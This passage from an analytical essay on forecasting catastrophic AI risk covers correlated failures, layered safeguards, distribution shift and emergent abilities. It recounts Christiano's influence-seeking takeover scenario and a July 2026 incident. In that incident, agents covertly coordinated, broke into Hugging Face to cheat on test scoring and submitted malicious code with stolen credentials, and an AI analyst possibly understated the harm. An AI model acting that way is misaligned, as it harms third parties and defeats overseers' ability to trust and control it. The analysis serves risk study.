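| Chance that a given agent fails on a given day | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Chance of catastrophe within a year | below 10⁻¹⁵⁰ | 3.6% |
| Chance that 100 days pass without a catastrophe | almost 100% | 99% |

After 100 days, the forecaster has 100,000 daily results to check, including about 100 failures. This is a large record of precursors, but there is a 99% chance that the trigger hasn't occurred yet, in which case the record looks the same as if no trigger existed. Forecasting 0.10% for each agent when the true probability is 0.11% worsens the expected Brier score by only a hundred-millionth of a point. It would take about 82 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour independent failures over a shared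 trigger by a factor of 20.

Insurers call the risk of correlated failures "accumulation risk". According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), three companies provide the models for about 80% of the market, so a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models. Each company offers several families of models that don't all fail in the same way, which limits the damage.

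### Layers of safeguards

Developers often protect a model with several safeguards, so that one can stop what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that the success of this strategy, known as defence in depth, depends on how correlated the safeguards' failures are.

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for this, called the beta-factor model. Let p be the probability that a safeguard fails, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause that defeats every safeguard at once. The probability that two such safeguards both fail is then

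βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts and β, the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause, is zero, both fail once in a million attempts. If β is 0.1, both fail about once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind hardly helps, because the shared cause makes it fail too.

Testing each safeguard separately gives a good estimate of p but no information about β. Testing them together does give information about β, but slowly. A developer would need about 30,000 joint tests without a joint failure to rule out a β of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

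### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how much a developer can reduce β by having one company's model monitor another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

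Those models are now old, but newer studies show similar patterns. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested how well models judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with only 0.07 between a leading model and one with openly available weights. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak ones from the same company. Buying from several suppliers may therefore do little to prevent correlated failures.

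These results also affect how much a regulator should trust several AI forecasters who agree. Abaluck's plan relies on multiple evaluators built on leading models. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, then n of them are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7. The models were small, and Abaluck's evaluators might differ more. But if ten of them all put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, that could be much closer to one opinion than to ten.

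Voting doesn't necessarily correct errors that models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that got a question wrong usually gave the same wrong answer.

Redundancy can still be useful when failures are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote versions of the same missile-defence program. In the repeat, AI agents wrote 48 versions, using various models and three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many versions contained the same geometry mistake.

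Even so, taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed most mistakes that only one version made, but couldn't remove those that two of the three shared.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how correlated failures could lead to a lasting loss of human control. In this scenario, people have given AI systems control of much of the economy, law enforcement and the military. Training has rewarded systems that perform well, and some of them perform well because they seek influence and being useful helps them gain it.

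Isolated systems sometimes fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People recognise the general danger but can't tell how large it is, and reducing their dependence on AI would be expensive.

In Christiano's scenario, a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes a few AI systems fail. Their failures worsen the disruption, which pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained for, and more of them fail. Systems that were cooperating to gain influence now have more to gain by seizing it. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure" and expects that people could not recover from a large enough one.

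The cascade doesn't depend entirely on influence-seeking, since ordinary systems and human institutions would also break down under unfamiliar conditions. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and the essay describes a scenario without giving its probability.

Christiano warns that if people are good at stopping small failures early, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". A forecaster's precursor record would then contain many small failures, all from calm conditions, and nothing between those and the catastrophe in severity.

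### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

A medium-sized warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how it happened. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks. Each was supposed to work alone, but some found that they could leave messages for one another in a system meant for downloading software.

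About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the tests were scored so they could cheat.

Part of the correlation came from a shared trigger. OpenAI had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, and agents given them looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI later found that 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the activity also came from copies of one unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent.

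The rest came from agents influencing each other. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so at most about 3.5% joined overall. If each agent had joined independently at that rate, we would expect at most about 19 of the 533 to take part, but at least 480 did. The agents on the board were not typical, because many had impossible tasks. Still, a forecaster who knew only the overall rate would have had no reason to expect hundreds of agents to act together.

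The agents were also more capable together than any one of them was alone. METR thinks that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The harm from 700 agents failing together can therefore be much greater than 700 times the harm from one.

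Smaller clusters had occurred earlier. In May, agents in training left each other notes in the same software system, and in late June agents took control of it and kept control until it crashed on 4 July. On 27 June, staff had traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. OpenAI made some repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, the day before agents set up the new message board.

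OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the unreleased model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. A forecaster could have predicted the overall rate almost perfectly and still missed the rise in serious cases.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot. The incident doesn't show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests. In later experiments, OpenAI's instructions for its public models could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems during these tasks.

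The investigation shows how a safeguard can share the weaknesses of what it checks. METR had too many transcripts to read, so it relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to analyze them, and one of those models had taken part in the attack. A footnote quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes an agent that used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious, and a second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR had no specific evidence that either analyst did this on purpose.

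### Forecasting joint failures

A defender of precursor records can reply that forecasters should predict correlation too. An agency could ask them for the probability that several AI systems will have security incidents in the same week, and score the answers like any other forecast.

Suppose 20 AI systems each have a 5% chance of an incident in any week. If the incidents are independent, five or more systems will have one in the same week about 0.26% of the time. Now suppose a shared trigger occurs in 2% of weeks and raises each system's chance to 50%, while the risk in other weeks is slightly lower, so the average is still 5%. Five or more systems will then have incidents in 2.1% of weeks. If the trigger is real, weekly forecasts of whether five or more systems will have incidents would take a little over two years, on average, to favour, by a factor of 20, a forecaster who allows for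 the trigger over one who assumes independence. Forecasts about individual systems would take far longer to distinguish the two forecasters, if they ever did.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how much more often two models give the same wrong answer than expected from their error rates and the appeal of each wrong answer. It finds that differences in how models generate their answers help predict this excess correlation.

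The reply is right that joint forecasts are a better test than separate ones. But forecasts of small joint failures may still reveal little about large ones. Suppose three systems each fail half the time, and every pair fails together a quarter of the time. All three might fail together a quarter of the time, or never:

| Equally likely outcomes | Each system fails | Each pair fails together | All three fail together |
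|---|---|---|---|
| Only A fails; only B fails; only C fails; all three fail | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| None fails; A and B fail; A and C fail; B and C fail | 50% | 25% | Never |

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that failure rates for single models and pairs cannot determine how often three or more fail together. Chen then measured the practical effect with 67 models and 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on how often pairs failed together predicted 2.1%. The underestimate grew with group size, from none for pairs to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67 models.

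That is encouraging in one way, because assuming independence would have led to a prediction of almost zero. Knowing how often pairs of models failed together closed about 40% of the gap. However, the correlation depended on the kind of task. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 science questions when they were multiple-choice, but every model failed on the same ten when Chen removed the answer options. How often models fail together on one kind of task may therefore not predict how often they do on another, even when the subject is the same.

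How well small clusters of failures predict large ones depends on why the failures are correlated. If failures spread from one agent to the next, small clusters can be quite informative. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one way this happens, in which an agent accepts another's faulty output as correct and passes it on. Agents built on the same model are less likely to catch the error.

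Suppose each failing agent makes R others fail on average, as in the spread of an infection, and there are always more agents for the failure to reach:

| R | Average cluster size | Share of clusters with only one agent | Chance that a cluster reaches 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | Less than 1 in 50 billion |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 0.14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 1.1 | No limit | 33% | 19% |

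An agency that observed 50 to 100 clusters could usually tell an R of 0.8 from one of 0.9, even if very few of the clusters were large. But the estimate is useful only while R stays the same. A more persistent model or a new way for agents to communicate could raise R from 0.9 to 1.1, which would make large clusters 11 times as likely. OpenAI's agents had both by July, so the clusters in May were probably a poor guide to what followed.

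A shared trigger may produce no small clusters. In the example of 1,000 agents, the faulty update makes either all of them fail or none, so there are no failures of intermediate size between one ordinary failure and the catastrophe. Nuclear engineers face a similar difficulty when they estimate how often two, three or more backup components fail together. They have very few cases in which many failed, and must combine data from plants that differ.

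For triggers of this kind, it would help more to find out what the systems share, such as a model, update process or cloud provider. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* recommends auditing whole populations of AI systems for correlation as well as evaluating each model, much as financial regulators monitor risks that banks share. An audit could identify a faulty update that would reach all 1,000 agents, but forecasters would still have to judge how likely that update was.

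## Qualitatively new capabilities

A precursor record is evidence about the AI systems that existed when the forecaster built it. Using it to judge forecasts about later systems assumes that those systems are similar enough, but new models can often do things that earlier ones couldn't. Statisticians call such a change in the conditions behind the data "distribution shift".

### Carrying a record over to new conditions

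An agency can sometimes correct for a shift. Let x describe the conditions of a case, such as how closely people supervise an AI agent. Let p(x) be the share of cases in the record with those conditions, and q(x) their share in future. The agency gives each past forecast the weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves that if the probability of each outcome under given conditions stays the same, the average penalty for miscalibration in future equals a weighted average of the penalties in the record. The method also requires that any conditions with a nonzero probability in future had a nonzero probability in the record.

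Suppose an agency has 1,000 forecasts about AI agents, and agents are about to start working unattended much more often:

| | Supervised | Unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the record, p | 90% | 10% |
| Share next year, q | 40% | 60% |
| Weight, q/p | 4/9 | 6 |
| Incidents in the record | 36 of 900 | 14 of 100 |

A forecaster who gave each of 1,000 cases a 5% chance looks calibrated, because 50 incidents occurred. Weighting those incidents to match next year's cases gives 36 × 4/9 + 14 × 6 = 100, so the agency can see in advance that 5% will be half the true rate.

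Now suppose all 1,000 agents were supervised, and 40 had incidents. The weight for unattended agents would be 0.6 divided by zero. Next year's incident rate is 0.4 × 4% + 0.6r, where r is the unknown rate for unattended agents, so it could be anywhere from 1.6% to 61.6%. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) explains that where the old data have no cases, any probability for an outcome is consistent with them. More data of the same kind may not help. A theorem in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) shows that a learner with infinitely many possible training examples can still fail on cases outside them.

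A small overlap is not much better than none. If one of the 1,000 agents had been unattended, its weight would be 600, and that case would largely determine the answer. By a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the weighted record would be worth about three equally weighted forecasts, compared with 265 in the first example. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) assumes that no weight exceeds a fixed limit U. Its bound on the forecaster's error multiplies mistakes in estimating the weights by (1 + U)⁴, which is 2,401 when U is 6 and about 130 billion when U is 600. Actual errors would be far smaller, but the guarantee weakens quickly as U grows. Statisticians can shrink large weights to make the result less erratic, but *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that this corrects less of the shift.

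The agency could create overlap by describing the cases more broadly. For example, "a customer uses a leading AI model" fits both past and future cases. But reweighting assumes that the incident rate under that description stays the same, and it may change as models become more capable. Park and colleagues train a system to find features on which old and new cases look alike. This helps with overlap, but cases that look alike may still have different outcomes.

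*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) makes the general point that predicting beyond the data requires an assumption about how new cases relate to old ones. For a biological attack, a forecaster might assume that the attacker must still grow and spread a pathogen, however capable the AI model is. That is a claim about biology, and a good record of predicting benchmark results is no evidence for it.

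### Three kinds of new capability

How much a record can help depends on what is new:

| What is new | What the record can contain | What it can't contain |
|---|---|---|
| More of a known ability | Scored forecasts of earlier levels | Results at levels no model has reached |
| A known ability passes the point where serious harm becomes feasible | Scored forecasts of when models would pass that point | How often catastrophe follows |
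| An ability nobody had listed | How often unlisted abilities appeared before | Any forecast of this one |

METR's time horizon is a good example of a metric that tracks growth in a known ability. It measures the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a human. Forecasters can predict it and have their predictions scored within months. These predictions still go beyond the data, but only by extending a trend with many earlier points.

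The second row matters most for Abaluck's contract. Someone who correctly predicted that OpenAI's Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity has shown skill at forecasting hacking ability. But no earlier cases show how often such a model leads to a disaster.

An astonishing ability does not necessarily belong in the last row. Researchers were asking when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem years before it did, so their forecasts could be scored, even if they were very bad. If nobody had listed an ability, there are no forecasts of it to score, and no forecaster's record looks any worse after it appears.

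### Do capabilities arrive smoothly?

Steady progress would give forecasters more warning, and progress looks fairly steady on broad measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 that month. Adding 14 points a year gives 161 for June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

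However, this trend replaced a slower one. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found that the highest score had risen by only about 8 points a year before April 2024. Extrapolating that pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 would have given about 146 two years later, which is 16 points too low.

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 beat the newer trend as well. It scored 174, up from the previous record of 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The trend line starting at o1-mini would have reached only about 167 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly six months early. One result doesn't establish another change of pace, especially as the scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, ran from 159 to 166.

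Even a smooth index could hide sudden changes. Suppose an index counts how many of 100 tasks AI can do, and models go from always failing to always succeeding at each task within a month. If models master two new tasks every month, the index rises by two points a month. A forecaster could predict the index exactly without knowing whether the next task will be writing poetry or designing a virus.

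Progress on real benchmarks is uneven too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when Astra led the index with 166, it scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three ahead on software engineering. High scores are also an unreliable guide to practical work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

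Forecasters outside the labs also learn about new models late. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) points out that an internal Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, while Fable 5.2, the best public model, scored 179.4. One commenter replied that this was on trend, which would be more evidence of steady progress. But a record based on public models would still not cover any new capabilities of the internal model. Abaluck's evaluators would at least have access to that model.

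### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued for years about whether some abilities really appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models below a certain size got almost every answer wrong, and accuracy rose sharply above that size.

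In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, steady improvement on each digit barely raises the score until nearly all of them are right. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, progress looked much smoother.

The same thing happens with any task that needs several steps. Suppose there are ten, all of them must succeed, and they succeed or fail independently:

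| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The jump can be harmful even though the metric explains it. If a biological attack has ten necessary steps, the attacker must complete all of them, so a steady improvement in each step's success rate from 70% to 90% makes the whole attack about 12 times as likely to succeed.

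Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is still encouraging for precursor forecasting. An agency could anticipate the jump by measuring each step separately, even though records of completed attacks alone would show nothing until late. But it would have to know what the steps were, and a model might find a way to skip one.

Some jumps in performance remain even with metrics that register gradual improvement. Using such metrics, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until they became good enough at predicting text.

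That debate was mainly about what happens as developers make similar models larger. More recent surprises have come from changes in how developers build models. Epoch's index began rising faster around when labs introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Extrapolating from the size of earlier models would not have predicted either change, even if every ability had grown smoothly with size.

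### Errors that all lean one way

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI, and so did most forecasters over the 18 months that Todd reviewed in October 2026:

| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
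| Most forecasters | A three-hour METR time horizon, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | AI solved one, with a computer-checked proof, in September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most, but two of Todd's five formal forecasts still predicted much slower progress than occurred. The other three outcomes fell within the stated ranges. Todd gives two main reasons for the misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often predicted a pace halfway between the old and the new. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that on these benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

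Not all forecasters made these errors. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most forecasters rightly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly good. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. Cybench is probably one of the benchmarks in that survey most relevant to catastrophe.

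Forecasting errors that all go in one direction distort tail estimates more than scattered errors of the same size. Suppose serious harm becomes feasible when a model scores 180 on some index, and next year's best score is normally distributed with a mean of 170 and a standard deviation of 4. The chance of passing 180 is then 0.6%. Suppose also that every forecaster gets the standard deviation right but sets the mean four points too high or too low.

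If half the forecasters choose 166 and half choose 174, their average probability of passing 180 is about 3.4%, which is too high by a factor of five. An agency that averaged the centres first would get 170, and so the right probability. If all the forecasters choose 166, their probability is about 0.02%, which is too low by a factor of 27, and consulting more forecasters who choose 166 doesn't help. For a threshold of 184, their probability is too low by a factor of nearly 70.

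An agency that knew the forecasts tended to be too low could add four points to each one, but it would also have to know when to stop adding them. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and then forecast more accurately, so adding four points might have made those later forecasts too high.

Forecasters haven't necessarily underestimated the risk of catastrophe by the same factor. They may also have underestimated progress on safeguards, and the two errors would partly cancel. Still, anyone who expects dangerous abilities to arrive later than they do will probably underestimate the chance of catastrophe in the next year.

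### Setting aside probability for the unlisted

A forecaster can allow for dangers without naming them all, by reserving some probability for unlisted abilities in addition to the total for the listed risks. This is clearly better than giving unlisted abilities a probability of zero, and it would help with the occupancy term, the error that arises when a test misses a dangerous kind of task. The hard part is deciding how large the reserve should be.

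Let U be the appearance, within a year, of a serious ability that nobody had listed. The reserve is then

P(U) × P(C|U).

Forecasts of P(U) could be scored. Before each new generation of models, an agency could publish a detailed list of abilities, and afterwards an independent panel could judge whether anything important was missing. Forecasters would be scored on how well they predicted the panel's verdict. The list would have to be specific, because an entry such as "helps attackers" would cover almost anything, and the panel would rarely find something missing.

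Incident reports can also help estimate the chance of a new kind of incident. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance of seeing something new from the number of things seen exactly once. If an agency sorted 200 incidents by cause, and 12 had causes that appeared only once, the chance that the next incident would have a new cause is about 12/200, or 6%. The method assumes that the mix of causes stays the same, which a new generation of models may change. The agency could check this by making the estimate from one generation's incidents and comparing it with the share of the next generation's incidents that have new causes.

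A forecaster who adds a 1% reserve to every estimate may be right on average but, like Ada, can't tell a regulator which release to worry about. A reserve that rises when a lab changes its training method or gives its agents new tools would be more informative. The panel's verdicts could show whether surprises are more common after such changes.

None of this tests P(C|U). Two forecasters with equally good records of predicting surprises could still disagree about it as widely as Dora and Emil. Evidence about how long developers take to notice a new ability, and how quickly they can withdraw a model, could help narrow the disagreement. But a forecaster would still have to judge how much harm the ability could do in that time without knowing what the ability was.
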